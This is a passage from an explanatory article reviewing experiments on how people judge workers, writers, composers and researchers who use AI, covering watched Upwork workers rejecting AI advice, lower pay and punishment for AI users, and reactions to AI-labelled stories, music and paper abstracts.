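| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| First answers that were right | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Final answers that were right | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Seconds spent on the first answer | 21.3 | 23.4 |

Workers switched less when the specialist could see it, and they made more mistakes as a result, even though she could see the mistakes too. They spent two more seconds on their first answers, perhaps trying a little harder to get them right, but the small rise in accuracy in the table is well within chance. The effect was similar for men and women, and for newcomers and veterans of the platform. In a companion study with the same task, Almog found that people also used AI less when watched even if others' opinion of them had no financial consequences.

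A worker who accepted every AI recommendation would have been right about 85% of the time. The unwatched group's accuracy was about six percentage points lower than that, and the watched groups' was almost nine points lower. Being watched therefore accounts for roughly a third of the watched groups' shortfall. The rest comes from whatever makes people reject good advice in private, such as too much faith in their own first impression.

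From the figure, the specialist could learn about more than a worker's AI use. Each switch was close to admitting that the first answer had been wrong, so the specialist could infer from frequent switching that the worker did badly alone. Workers might have been just as reluctant to switch if the second opinion had come from a person and the specialist could count how often they accepted it, but the experiment had no such group. In ordinary work, though, advice from a colleague in a meeting leaves little trace, as Almog points out, while software can log every recommendation that someone accepts, so people who feel the same about both kinds of help would still have more reason to worry about the AI.

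### The reassurance that did not help

Visible switching lowered AI use by 4.0 percentage points without the reassurance and by 4.6 with it, and it lowered accuracy by 2.8 and 2.6 points, respectively. Almog had expected the reassurance to make the third group worry less, because a specialist who already believed that the candidates were good should have inferred less from a high switching rate. But workers often explained in a later questionnaire that the reassurance raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI.

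He treats the reassurance as an approximation of a longer working relationship, in which an evaluator already knows what the worker can do. The approximation is weak because the message praised every candidate equally, so it gave none of them an advantage in competing for the limited number of second jobs. A manager who has worked with someone for years knows something about that particular person. The result therefore doesn't contradict the idea that the AI-use penalty shrinks among close colleagues, but it does suggest that general reassurance from an employer won't make people relax.

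### What the workers were afraid of showing

After the task, Almog let the workers choose a sentence to end the feedback on their public Upwork profiles. It could praise their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgment. He told the groups whose switching had been visible that the feedback would also show whether they had relied on the AI more or less than average. Because the workers expected future employers to read the sentence, they had a good reason to pick the trait they most wanted to show. If a label about AI made them worry about one weakness in particular, more of them should have picked the sentence that countered it.

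When workers expected the feedback to mention how much they had relied on AI, 25.8% chose confidence, compared with 11.9% when it would not. The share choosing effort fell from 57.3% to 48.7%, and the share choosing skill from 30.8% to about 25.5%. The workers seem to fear that relying on AI makes them look unsure of themselves, and readers in the Duke experiments did rate AI users as less self-assured.

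However, the instructions pushed workers in this direction by reminding the second and third groups that heavy reliance on AI might concern future employers and that the sentence could help with this. Confidence in one's own judgment is also the most obvious reply to a label about following a machine. Results were similar in a questionnaire without that label, in which 283 of the workers rated how important it was to signal each trait to employers. Confidence came last for work in general and first for work with AI. But the ratings had no consequences, and even in the feedback exercise effort remained the most popular choice.

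The feedback never disclosed how much anyone relied on AI. Northwestern's human subjects committee was concerned that disclosure could harm the workers, so Almog asked them whether they wanted this information included and promised to remove it for everyone if even one person objected. About 30% asked him to remove it. The other 70% include people who had used the AI less than average and could expect disclosure to make them look good.

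### When to follow the machine

Almog explains the fall in switching with a short model. Suppose the AI disagrees with a worker's first answer. Let p be her confidence, the probability that her own answer is right, and k the probability that the AI's answer is right.

1. If she keeps her answer, she is right with probability p. If she switches, she is right with probability k. Switching therefore adds k − p to the number of right answers she can expect.
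2. If the evaluator sees only accuracy, she should switch whenever p is below k.
3. If the evaluator also sees her switching and marks her down for it, each switch has a cost. Let L be that cost, measured in right answers. An L of 0.5 would mean that two switches hurt her score as much as one wrong answer.
4. Switching now gains her k − p − L, so she should switch only when p is below k − L.

When her confidence lies between k − L and k, the worker protects her score by keeping an answer she believes is probably worse than the AI's. In a sorting job, the harm is a mislabelled picture, but a radiologist faces the same choice if her supervisors notice how rarely she departs from the AI's diagnosis.

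The model also covers employers who reward AI use. L is then negative and the threshold rises above k, so workers accept the AI's answer even when they know better, and accuracy falls again. Rewarding the quantity of AI use can also produce waste. According to The Next Web, when employers counted tokens, the small units of text that a chatbot processes, staff learned to send it pointless questions to look like heavy users. Amazon scrapped an internal leaderboard of token use.

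The size of L depends on what workers expect the evaluator to think, which Almog did not measure directly. But he did test how workers judged each other, by asking 93 rehired workers, all from the groups whose switching had been visible, to score the profiles of 20 others who were also returning for the second job. Each profile showed only the person's accuracy in the first job and how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

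Each evaluator's pay for this exercise depended only on a partner's accuracy. Almog would pair the evaluator with one of the 20 people, with better odds for those the evaluator had ranked higher, and pay 25 cents for each image the partner then got right. An evaluator who cared about money had no reason to reward effort or independence for its own sake.

The evaluators marked people down for using AI anyway. An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a person's score by about one point, and an extra percentage point of switching lowered it by 0.36 points, so adopting three recommendations lowered the score slightly more than one wrong answer did. By these estimates, someone who got 80% right and switched on 50% of the images would score about 58 out of 100, while someone who got only 70% right but switched on 10% would score about 62. Individual results were clear enough to show a direction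 for 70 of the 93 evaluators, and 69 of those 70 penalised AI use.

They may have had a sensible reason. If two people are equally accurate, the one who switched less probably knew more of the answers herself, so an evaluator might expect her to do better next time. But the second job came with the same AI help, so skill without the AI mattered less than it might seem. The evaluators also had little money at stake. The second job had ten images, so a partner ten percentage points less accurate would have cost an evaluator about 25 cents on average. Some may have been willing to pay that much to act on their dislike of AI users.

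An L of 0.36 is roughly one third. With k at 0.85, the worker's threshold falls from 0.85 to about 0.52. The table below shows what that would mean for her.

| Her confidence in her first answer | Right answers gained by switching | Gain after the penalty | Not watched | Watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.55 | +0.22 | Switches | Switches |
| 50% | +0.35 | +0.02 | Switches | Switches |
| 60% | +0.25 | −0.08 | Switches | Keeps her answer |
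| 80% | +0.05 | −0.28 | Switches | Keeps her answer |
| 90% | −0.05 | −0.38 | Keeps her answer | Keeps her answer |

This example is only illustrative and doesn't estimate how the workers decided. The penalty is based on how workers scored each other, and they may have expected the specialist to be harsher or kinder. The 85% is the AI's accuracy on all the images, and its accuracy could be different on the images where it disagreed with the worker.

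The model matches the direction of the workers' actual behaviour better than the details. In the table, a watched worker gives up only the closer calls, so she loses on average less than a third of a right answer for each recommendation she newly rejects. The published figures imply a much larger loss. When their switches were visible, workers made 4.3 fewer switches per 100 images and gained 3.5 fewer right answers from the AI (20.3 instead of 23.8). They therefore lost about 0.8 of a right answer for each switch they gave up, about as much as the average switch was worth to the unwatched group.

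A simulation by Almog leads to the same conclusion. When he cancelled 14% of the unwatched group's switches at random, their gain from the AI fell to 20.4 points, almost exactly the level of the watched groups. The watched workers were apparently not rejecting the AI only when the choice was nearly a toss-up. They may have followed a cruder rule, such as trying not to switch too often, or their confidence may have been a poor guide to whether they were right.

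### Lower pay for people who used AI

The Upwork workers were worried about a future contract, but AI use can also reduce what people are willing to pay. Across the 13 studies in *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026), 4,956 participants consistently set lower pay for workers who used AI than for those who did not. This held across different tasks, types of employment, forms and timings of payment, and ways of asking participants to name an amount. It also held across different perceptions of the work's quality, so lower perceived quality does not fully explain the lower pay.

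Christoph Riedl, whose advice to employees came up earlier, is one of the researchers. The Next Web described these 13 studies as a meta-analysis, but the team ran them itself and measured pay. An earlier version of the paper, *The AI Penalization Effect* (2025), found the same pattern in 11 studies with 3,846 participants.

People paid AI users less even when real money went to real gig workers, who take short paid jobs online. The pay cut is therefore not limited to the studies that used hypothetical cases, where it is easy to be stingy because the worker is invented.

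A client can pay a freelancer less for using AI without thinking less of her. Suppose a client pays a translator $200 for a job that normally takes ten hours, then learns that she finished it in two with AI. The client may think her as able as before and still feel that $200 is too much for two hours of work. Another client may see the $200 as the price of a good translation, however long it took. The first client thinks pay should depend on hours worked, and would presumably also object to paying $200 to a translator who worked that fast without AI.

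Kim and colleagues attribute the pay cut to perceptions of effort and agency. They define agency as the degree to which a person is "the originating source of the core intellectual or creative contribution" in a task. Effort and agency often go together, but not always. One illustrator might design a poster and let AI fill in the colours, while another might ask AI for the design and spend just as long colouring it by hand. Both put in the same effort, but the first had more agency because she came up with the design.

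Kim and colleagues found that workers who kept creative control over the core of a task recovered most of the lost pay. This is hard to explain by effort alone, because a worker who gives the routine parts to AI still saves time. It suggests that payers care more about who did the core of the task than about whether the worker took a shortcut. The evidence for agency is also stronger than the Duke evidence for perceived laziness, because the way workers used AI was associated with a difference in actual pay, while the Duke evidence rested on a correlation between two ratings.

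Workers can benefit from this only if the person paying them knows how they used AI. Otherwise, as Riedl warned, managers tend to assume that the AI took the lead, and usage records will not correct that assumption. As The Next Web notes, a token count shows how much text passed between a person and a chatbot but not what the chatbot contributed, and the co-author credit that coding assistants add to a program does not identify the code they wrote.

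Some developers are trying to show what AI contributed to a piece of work. OpenHands, an open-source coding platform, adds a footnote to any line that an AI wrote. A team at IBM built a toolkit that produces a statement of who did what, based on people's records of how much a chatbot generated and what a human checked. The team modelled the toolkit on the system scientists use to credit each author of a paper. Such statements may help with pay, but only if managers believe them, and Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell even when people said AI had only proofread their work.

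The pay cut was also smaller when the worker's contract did not let the employer reduce pay. This shows that freelancers are the most exposed, because they negotiate each job separately and a client who disapproves of AI can offer less next time or leave out a bonus. A salaried employee keeps the same wage whatever the manager thinks, but the manager's disapproval can still affect promotions, which contracts usually don't cover. Deepak, the developer in India, thought that crediting his coding agents had delayed his promotion, and a fixed salary could not have protected him from that.

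### Paying to punish

A client may save money by paying an AI user less. In the emoji-counting experiment described at the start, however, the judges had to spend their own money to take away a counter's bonus, and nobody received the money they took away. Niszczota and Grützner designed it this way to test whether people who disapprove of AI users will pay to act on it.

Each of the 491 judges first looked at the five grids to see how tedious the counting was, then made decisions about 13 counters. One counter had no access to AI. For six others, the software had recorded how many of the grids they used AI on, from none to all five. The remaining six had reported this number themselves. The researchers randomly chose one of the 13 decisions to put into effect. They had picked grids that Google's Gemini model counted correctly, so counters who used AI did not risk a wrong answer.

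| Grids on which the counter used AI (recorded) | Average share of bonus destroyed | Share destroyed by the median judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 0% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 5% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 10% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 15% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 20% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 20% |

The averages rise steadily, but the median judge was much milder. The gap between the averages and the medians means that a minority destroyed a very large share of the bonus, or all of it. Some judges also took money from people who had used no AI. Earlier experiments had found that a few people will destroy a stranger's earnings for no apparent reason, so only the increase of about 26 percentage points is a punishment for using AI.

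The judges destroyed more because of how the counters had earned the money, not because of inequality. All the bonuses were equal, so a judge who merely resented other people's good fortune would have destroyed the same amount of each. The judges were also paid more in total than the counters.

Punishment was cheap, however. Destroying 36 pence cost a judge about 7 pence, and since only one decision in 13 took effect, the expected cost of each decision was about half a penny. Judges could have wiped out an entire bonus for 20 pence, half of what they were given to spend. The experiment shows that people will give up a small amount of money to punish an AI user, but they might not do so if it cost them a day's pay.

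The fines did not always make AI a bad choice for the counters. They earned 20 pence for each grid they got right, and using AI on a grid cost them about 5 pence more in fines. A counter who would otherwise have got the grid wrong still earned more by using AI, while one who could have counted it correctly alone gave up about 5 pence to save some time. By this rough calculation, the penalty for one use of AI was about a quarter of the value of a right answer, close to the third that Upwork workers imposed on each other. It is rough because the judges never saw a counter with a wrong answer. The Upwork evaluators could tell themselves that they were predicting future accuracy, but the emoji judges did not have that reason, because they had nothing to predict.

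The more grids a counter solved with AI, the less competent (a correlation of −0.49) and the lazier (0.49) the judges rated them. Judges who gave a counter worse ratings also tended to destroy more of the bonus. Counting frogs requires patience more than talent, so it is odd that AI use was as strongly correlated with competence ratings as with laziness ratings. Niszczota and Grützner warn that some judges may have chosen ratings to fit the fines they had already imposed, which would make ratings and fines look more closely connected than they were.

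Judges who often used language models were more lenient towards heavy AI use, but those who liked technology or said they understood the models well were not. Frequent users also tended to say they understood the models (a correlation of 0.77), so the experiment cannot separate the effect of practice from that of knowledge very well.

Judging one counter after another may have drawn attention to AI use and encouraged the judges to give each level a different fine. Niszczota and Grützner repeated the analysis using only the first set of counters that each judge saw and found similar results. Earlier sets could not have influenced these judgments, though most judges still compared several levels of use within the first set.

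The more serious limitation is the task, which was counting emojis. A worker who lets AI do the counting has contributed almost nothing. By Kim and colleagues' reasoning, this is close to the worst case, because the worker has no core contribution left. Someone who uses AI to improve a piece of writing may still have supplied the ideas, and Niszczota and Grützner accept that judges might treat such work differently.

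Both the judges and the counters came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for small payments. Niszczota and Grützner suggest that online workers may be lenient with one another, in which case the general public would punish AI users more. But online workers might instead punish AI users more than the public would, since people who earn money from tedious online tasks have more reason than most to resent someone who automates such work.

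Few jobs let people destroy a colleague's bonus, and Niszczota and Grützner expect disapproval at work to take less direct forms, such as lower performance ratings or less cooperation. The judges had to pay to destroy a bonus, whereas withholding help, as the coworkers in Wu and Jiao's survey did, saves effort.

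## Readers and listeners of AI-assisted writing and music

Many people want a story or a song to come from a person, while a count of emojis is equally good whoever does it. If they dislike AI because it replaces that person, the penalty for using AI should be especially large for creative work. Raj, Berg and Seamans measured this penalty in 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants between March 2023 and June 2024 (*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, 2026). The penalty was small, but nothing they tried reliably reduced it.

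### Sixteen experiments on stories and poems

In nearly all the experiments, participants read a poem or a piece of prose by ChatGPT. The researchers told some of them that AI had written it and the rest that a human had, usually "a participant in a prior study". Participants then rated the text's creativity and quality and how much they enjoyed it or, in later experiments, its appeal. Only the label differed, so the results don't measure how well AI writes, as Raj stresses in PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*.

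The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The trade-magazine article *The authenticity penalty* gives an effect size d of 0.24, with a significant drop in 14 of the 16 experiments. The effect is about half the size of the loss of trust in the managing director who drafted a dismissal letter with ChatGPT, and about a sixth of the size of the drop in rated skill for the Johns Hopkins doctor who relied on AI. But participants in those two studies were judging a person, while the readers in these experiments had the text in front of them. Similarly, the Chinese engineers gave the programmer a lower rating but did not rate the code lower.

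A small experiment can easily miss an effect of this size, because an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.24 requires about 270 readers per label. Raj, Berg and Seamans themselves reported no meaningful effect for short stories in *Art-ificial Intelligence* (March 2023). Todasco and Cesare (2026) found no reliable effect either in *Know Your Author*, with 254 readers across three labels. Their readers rated two very short AI-written stories at 4.72 out of 7 when the author was supposedly human, 4.52 when it was an AI system, and 4.37 when the page named no author. The gap between the human and AI labels is a d of about 0.14, but by a rough calculation the 95% interval runs from −0.17 to 0.45, which is consistent with both no penalty and the penalty found in the larger experiments.

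The low rating for stories without an author line may be due to chance, but the 16 experiments had no such group, so part of their gap could be a bonus for the human label, especially if readers were impressed that an ordinary study participant could write so well. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, also found that labels shifted people's judgments of literary passages by 13.7 percentage points in favour of the supposed human.

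Raj and colleagues used most of their experiments to look for something that would shrink the penalty. According to their *Online Appendix*, they compared poems with prose and first-person with third-person narration. They asked some readers to judge artistry and others to judge objective quality. They also had readers first read an article about AI's emotional or cognitive abilities, and they gave the AI a name, a gender and a portrait. A few changes seemed to matter, but only in one experiment each. The penalty was smaller for stories about aliens in one experiment, but the next did not replicate this and found a larger penalty for stories about animals. Giving the AI human features increased the penalty in one experiment and made no difference in two repeats.

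Of the remedies that failed, crediting a person alongside the AI matters most to authors. In the last two experiments, some readers were told that a person had written the text using an AI model. One experiment used prize-winning stories from a competition held between 2018 and 2022, so poor AI prose could not explain the result. Ratings fell by 0.393 points when the text was labeled as written by AI alone and by 0.390 points when it was labeled as written by a person using AI. Readers were not told what the person had done, and they may have assumed it was very little, as Christoph Riedl says managers do.

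Lower ratings do not necessarily change what readers do. Martin Abel gave 654 people a story labelled as human or AI writing and asked how much they would pay, or work, to finish it. They rated the AI-labelled story lower, but they spent as long reading it and would pay and work as much for the ending. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more. In one of the 16 experiments, the label also made little difference to readers' willingness to give up a ten-cent bonus to read another sample. The clients in Kim and colleagues' studies did pay AI users less, but they were deciding what a worker deserved, whereas Abel's readers were buying something they wanted.

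### Authenticity and effort

Raj and colleagues think readers enjoy AI-labelled writing less because it seems less authentic. In the eight experiments that measured perceived authenticity, the label lowered ratings by 0.327 points. In a mediation analysis, the method the Duke researchers used for perceived laziness, lower perceived authenticity accounts for 0.292 points of this drop. The remaining 0.034 points could be due to chance.

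This analysis has the same weakness as the Duke analysis. The researchers' appendix also shows that other ratings could explain the penalty. In various experiments, the penalty disappeared or reversed when the analysis held constant the effort readers perceived, their emotional response, or their liking for the author. Authenticity is a somewhat better explanation than these, since it accounted for the penalty in every experiment that measured it. The feeling that AI threatened human identity did not explain the penalty.

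Effort looks like a weaker explanation for judgments of the work. In Todasco and Cesare's study, readers guessed that a story had taken 148 minutes to write when it was labeled as written by a human and six minutes when it was labeled as written by an AI. (These are geometric means, which reduce the influence of extreme guesses.) Readers who guessed longer times also enjoyed the story more. But if believing that a story took longer made readers enjoy it more, the 23-fold difference in guesses should have produced a clear difference in enjoyment, and it did not. Some readers may instead have assumed that a story they liked had taken longer to write.

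Effort matters more for opinions of the author. McGuire's *Creative Collaboration With Artificial Intelligence Negatively Impacts Creator Reputation* compared people who created something with AI to people who did so with another human. Evaluators' ratings of the work did not reliably differ between the two groups, but evaluators thought the AI users had put in less effort and therefore found them less competent and less warm.

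In music, the penalty seems to depend on the genre. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (Stammer, Strauss and Knees, 2025) reviews experiments by Shank and colleagues in which listeners liked classical excerpts less if they thought AI had composed them, but showed no such reaction to electronic music. Another team found bias against AI among players of Irish folk music, where tradition matters a lot. Several other experiments found no bias. In Stammer and colleagues' own experiment, 178 people listened to AI-generated tracks in 15 styles, and their general attitude to AI was the strongest predictor measured of how much they liked the tracks.

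### A famous composer and a student

Joel Carnevale, Anand Benegal and Lynne Vincent asked whether fame protects a composer who admits to using AI. People might give an established artist the benefit of the doubt, or they might hold the artist to a higher standard. As Carnevale (2026), in *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they’ve collaborated with AI*, describes the experiment, participants all heard the same short piece, supposedly from a video game soundtrack. Some believed that it was by Hans Zimmer, who has won Academy Awards for his film music, and others that it was by a first-year music student. Half of each group also learned that the composer had worked "in collaboration with AI technology". The real composer was Benegal, Carnevale says in an interview with Nickels, in *Should Artists Admit They Use AI?*

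FIU's *AI may boost productivity* (2026) reports that disclosing AI use substantially lowered ratings of prestige and creative competence for both supposed composers, Zimmer and a student. Zimmer's name helped only in that participants assumed he had relied on AI less than the student had, though nobody had told them how much either had used it.

This result fits poorly with the idea that the competence penalty is mostly an inference about ability. Someone who knows Zimmer's film scores should learn almost nothing about his talent from one game soundtrack, so his rating should hardly have changed. Participants may have been rating the creativity he showed in this piece, or they may have disapproved of an artist delegating his art. Some may also have known that the real Zimmer has said he would not compose with AI, in which case the disclosure made him look inconsistent.

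### No reward for saying that you did without

The second experiment concerned an advertising employee who had won several industry awards. In one version she said she used AI in her creative work, and in another she said she used it only for administrative tasks such as scheduling meetings. In a third she said she avoided AI because creativity should come from a person's own thoughts and experiences. In the fourth she didn't mention AI.

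Using AI for creative work harmed the creator's reputation, and using it only for administration harmed it slightly less. FIU attributes the harm mainly to doubts about authenticity, although scheduling a meeting with AI doesn't make an advertisement less authentic. Perhaps participants doubted that she used AI only for scheduling. Saying that she avoided AI on principle helped her reputation no more than saying nothing about AI.

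That last result is a problem for any scheme that relies on voluntary disclosure. Suppose a magazine invites its writers to say whether they used AI. If readers rewarded "no AI" statements, all the writers who had used none would make one. Readers would then suspect anyone who kept quiet, so AI users would gain little from silence. But if readers don't reward the statement, writers who used no AI have no reason to make it, and AI users can stay silent alongside them. If 60 out of 100 writers used AI and ten of them admit it, only those ten are penalized, because readers can't tell the other 50 from the 40 who used none.

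The employee's statement also included an opinion about where creativity should come from, which might have irritated some participants and cancelled out any small benefit from denying AI use. However, denying AI use brought no clear benefit to the CDC or the emoji counters either. Carnevale expects showing the creative process live to become more valuable, which makes sense because a denial is easy to fake and a live demonstration is harder.

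### Letters, instructions and diaries

Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, compared writing with six different aims: to persuade, interact with someone, reflect, describe, explore ideas or imagine. Their 18 texts, all written entirely by AI, included an apology, a letter to a friend in hospital, a diary entry, operating instructions and an academic essay. The 261 participants, all in Japan, each read four texts and rated the author. The researchers then told them that some share of the text, from 0% to 100%, was "generated or edited by AI", highlighted the supposedly AI-written sentences, and asked them to rate the author again. The analysis used 990 of these evaluations.

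Readers found an author less trustworthy, caring, competent and likable, and were less keen on future contact, the more of the text they were told AI had written. If the AI share in the statistical model is in standard deviations from 50%, as its numbers suggest, the author of a factual text lost about 0.8 points on each seven-point trust question when AI had supposedly written half of it, and about 1.6 points when AI had supposedly written it all. Readers rated the same author twice, with only the disclosure in between, which probably encouraged them to change their answers, so the drops are likely to be smaller in ordinary reading.

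Letters and other social messages fared worst. Their writers lost about a third of a point more on trust than writers of factual description, and half a point more on caring and likability. Perceived competence fell on average in both social and persuasive writing, but by less than in factual description, where it fell a lot. Nakano and colleagues write that AI use "boosted" perceived competence in social and persuasive writing, but their model only compares those texts with factual description.

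Readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI were more forgiving. As the AI share grew, those who felt able to use AI to solve problems marked the author down less on competence, and those who felt able to recognise AI marked the author down less on trust and likability. These readers still reacted negatively, and the kind of writing mattered more than their confidence with AI. McGuire likewise found that AI developers and others with high AI literacy judged creators less harshly, but Raj and colleagues found no consistent difference by familiarity with AI tools.

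Readers' comments show that the disclosure itself changed how they saw the text. In 132 of 929 comments, readers complained of mechanical or unnatural style, although they had read the same words before the disclosure and the software had picked the "AI" sentences at random. In 58 comments, people who had just been told that a text contained no AI reacted to the news, and many thought better of the author for it. This seems to conflict with the advertising experiment, but here the researchers vouched for the absence of AI, right after asking for a first opinion, whereas the advertising employee was speaking for herself.

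### Editing a draft or writing it

"AI was used" can mean that a chatbot corrected the punctuation or that it wrote the piece. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) studied these uses separately in *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* They collected 407 short argumentative essays and stories from online workers. Some writers worked alone, some wrote their own drafts and could use ChatGPT only to polish them, and others had ChatGPT write the first draft and then directed its revisions. Another 786 people each rated six texts from one to five stars, either with or without an accurate account of how the writers had worked.

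Readers rated both essays and stories lower when told that ChatGPT had written the draft. When told that it had edited the text, they rated stories lower but not essays, at least not significantly. Telling them that the writer had worked alone made no significant difference, which is further evidence that people get no credit for avoiding AI.

Disclosure also made ratings of the same text vary significantly more, both for essays that ChatGPT had drafted and for stories it had edited. Some readers evidently cared much more than others. Those who were confident in their own writing took off 0.32 stars for an AI-drafted essay and 0.26 for an AI-drafted story. Those less familiar with ChatGPT took off 0.39 and 0.28. For edited stories, though, the drop came mainly from readers who knew ChatGPT well. When the average penalty is a third of a star, one reader can therefore take off nothing and another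 a full star, so an author with only two or three judges depends heavily on who they are.

The penalty did not necessarily make AI a bad choice. Without disclosure, readers rated AI-drafted texts significantly higher than unaided ones, and some of that advantage may have remained after disclosure. However, the writers chose how to work, so better writers may have ended up in one group. Disclosure significantly changed the makeup of the top fifth of essays, with fewer drafted by ChatGPT, but barely changed the ranking of stories.

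Later work supports Li and colleagues on drafting. The 16 experiments confirmed the penalty for stories, and Nakano and colleagues found that it grows with the share AI wrote. The evidence for wider disagreement is weaker. Todasco and Cesare's ratings varied somewhat more under the AI label than under the human one, but the difference could be due to chance. However, they found that enthusiasm for AI made readers much more willing to recommend an AI-labelled story and only a little more willing to recommend a human-labelled one, which would widen disagreement.

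It remains disputed whether editing with AI is safer than drafting with it, because the "edited" label on health messages and the admission of AI proofreading both did harm. Li and colleagues' raters, however, read a full sentence about who had written the draft, and they rated an essay rather than deciding whether to trust its author.

### Essays and research papers

Readers in the study by Nakano and colleagues gave different reasons for marking down different kinds of writing. The table shows the number of negative comments they made about three of the six kinds. "Exploring ideas" is the closest to scholarly work because it included the academic essay and a policy report.

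| Reason for a lower opinion of the author | Social messages | Factual description | Exploring ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text lost its sincerity | 22 | 7 | 9 |
| AI was wrong for the occasion | 29 | 4 | 5 |
| The author seemed less credible or expert | 7 | 39 | 37 |
| The author made too little effort | 10 | 11 | 19 |
| The style seemed awkward | 21 | 22 | 22 |

Hardly anyone expects a policy report to be heartfelt, so the kind of authenticity that matters in a letter or poem should matter much less in a research paper. Readers of informative texts worried about whether the author knew the subject. One said it was "unclear whether the author has actually verified that information". Reviewers cannot check everything, so this doubt is a more reasonable basis for marking down a paper than a loss of warmth. An author can also address it by showing the data or explaining how she checked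 the sources.

How much of the work AI does matters in both personal and informative writing. Readers objected to AI drafting in essays as well as stories, and they thought less of the author when AI had done a larger share of the work in all six kinds of text. For essays, editing was the only form of help that Li and colleagues' raters did not significantly penalise. These raters were online workers reading about 200 words on everyday topics, so experiments with scientific abstracts are a closer test of how researchers react.

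## How human readers and reviewers judge AI-assisted research papers

The opening example, in which a reviewer scored a paper half a point lower after reading its AI-use statement, is still hypothetical. As of November 2026, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues knew of no study that had tested whether such a statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating (*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, 2026). In the closest experiment they named, by Cheong and colleagues, readers rated a news article slightly lower when they saw a line disclosing the use of AI tools.

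*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found AI disclosure statements in 64% of the papers submitted to ICLR, the machine-learning conference. But authors decided whether to include one, so papers with and without a statement differ in other ways too, and simply comparing their scores would not measure any penalty for disclosure. Some statements also carry little information, such as one that appeared word for word in 95 submissions.

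A conference could run the missing test by showing the AI-use statement to a random half of each paper's reviewers and hiding it from the rest. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, has already run a randomised experiment in real peer review. In 2026 it assigned papers and reviewers to either a permissive or a conservative policy on the reviewers' own use of AI. According to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), average paper scores under the two policies differed by 0.002 points (95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071). An experiment on AI-use statements with the same precision would have about an 80% chance of detecting a penalty of 0.1 points.

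For now, reviewers have to decide for themselves how to interpret a statement that discloses AI use. Li (2026), in *AI Disclosure Without Protection*, read 15 policy documents from ten publishers, conferences and other bodies and found no guidance for reviewers on how to weigh an author's AI use. Only Wiley wrote that AI use is not grounds for rejection, but it did so in its advice to authors, and it asks them to disclose in the cover letter, which only editors see.

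The closest evidence comes from experiments on abstracts and research summaries and from review scores given to real conference papers. These studies measured different things. A reader who learns that AI helped with a paper may become less sure that the result is true, rate the paper lower, or think less of the authors, and any of these can happen without the others.

### Experts who knew, and experts who had to guess

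The experiment in *LLM or Human?* had 69 participants with a background in machine learning, most of whom held or were working towards a doctorate. The researchers took abstracts of machine-learning papers posted before ChatGPT's release and used a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to make two more versions of each. The model rewrote the original abstract for one version and wrote a new abstract from the rest of the paper for the other.

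Each participant judged one abstract from each of three papers. The researchers told about half of the participants how each abstract was written and asked the others to guess. Those guesses were no better than chance. Everyone then rated their agreement with 18 statements, such as "The abstract is trustworthy", from −2 to 2. The table shows the average scores for trust.

| Version of the abstract | Readers who had to guess | Readers who knew | Difference |
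|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.38 | 0.78 | +0.40 |
| Written by people, edited by AI | 0.28 | 0.83 | +0.55 |
| Generated by AI | 0.51 | 0.54 | +0.03 |

Readers who knew the abstracts' origin trusted all three versions more than readers who had to guess it, and the researchers conclude that transparency increased trust. That would contradict Schilke and Reimann, who found that disclosure reduced trust in all their experiments. But the researchers had asked the guessers to look for signs of AI, which people reading a paper without an AI-use statement have not been asked to do. The difference may therefore show that looking for AI lowers trust, and the researchers themselves suggest that disclosure lets readers stop looking and attend to the content. A third group that read the abstracts with no mention of AI would have shown whether disclosure leads to more trust than saying nothing.

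The abstracts written by people also gained 0.40 points when readers knew their origin, even though there was no AI use to admit, so the increase shared by all versions can't be a reaction to AI. Compared with the human version, the AI-edited abstracts gained 0.15 points more and the AI-generated ones 0.37 points less. This suggests that the experts penalised an abstract that AI had generated but not one it had edited, much as Li and colleagues' raters did with essays. The result is uncertain, because the researchers tested whether each average differed from zero, not whether the two groups differed from each other. With about 35 readers in each group, even the larger differences could be partly chance.

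The participants also saw all three versions of each abstract side by side and picked the one they preferred. Those who knew the origins chose the AI-edited version 55% of the time, while those who had to guess had no clear favourite. Both groups chose from the same texts, so the label probably made the edited version more attractive. One participant thought abstracts written by authors and language models together were consistently better than those written by either alone.

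Every participant had used language models, so use was close to normalised in this group, as it was among the engineers at Microsoft. But the researchers classed 26% as sceptics, who doubted that the models were suitable for academic tasks. If sceptics are the ones who mark authors down, a paper with three reviewers drawn at random from such a group has about a 60% chance of getting at least one who would do so.

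Several of the trust statements were about the research, such as whether readers trusted it or expected it to be of high quality, but none were about the authors' ability. A reader could prefer the edited abstract, believe the result, and still think a better writer would not have needed the help.

### Reviewers who saw only the text

If AI-drafted abstracts were worse, lower ratings for them would be fair. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they are worse, using a simulated conference. The researchers hired 297 people with a computer-science background, most of them students, to edit abstracts of 45 published papers. Some received the original abstract and others a version by GPT-4o, and only half of each group were told where the text came from. The editors earned $15 for taking part and another $15 if the reviewers accepted their work.

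The 159 paid reviewers, mostly graduate students, compared each edited abstract with the published original on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 meant equally good. Three reviewers judged each of the 891 abstracts, and an abstract passed if at least two of them scored it above 50.

| Starting text | Editor knew the source | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | No | 73.0% |
| Original abstract | Yes | 73.6% |
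| AI-generated abstract | No | 70.6% |
| AI-generated abstract | Yes | 77.3% |

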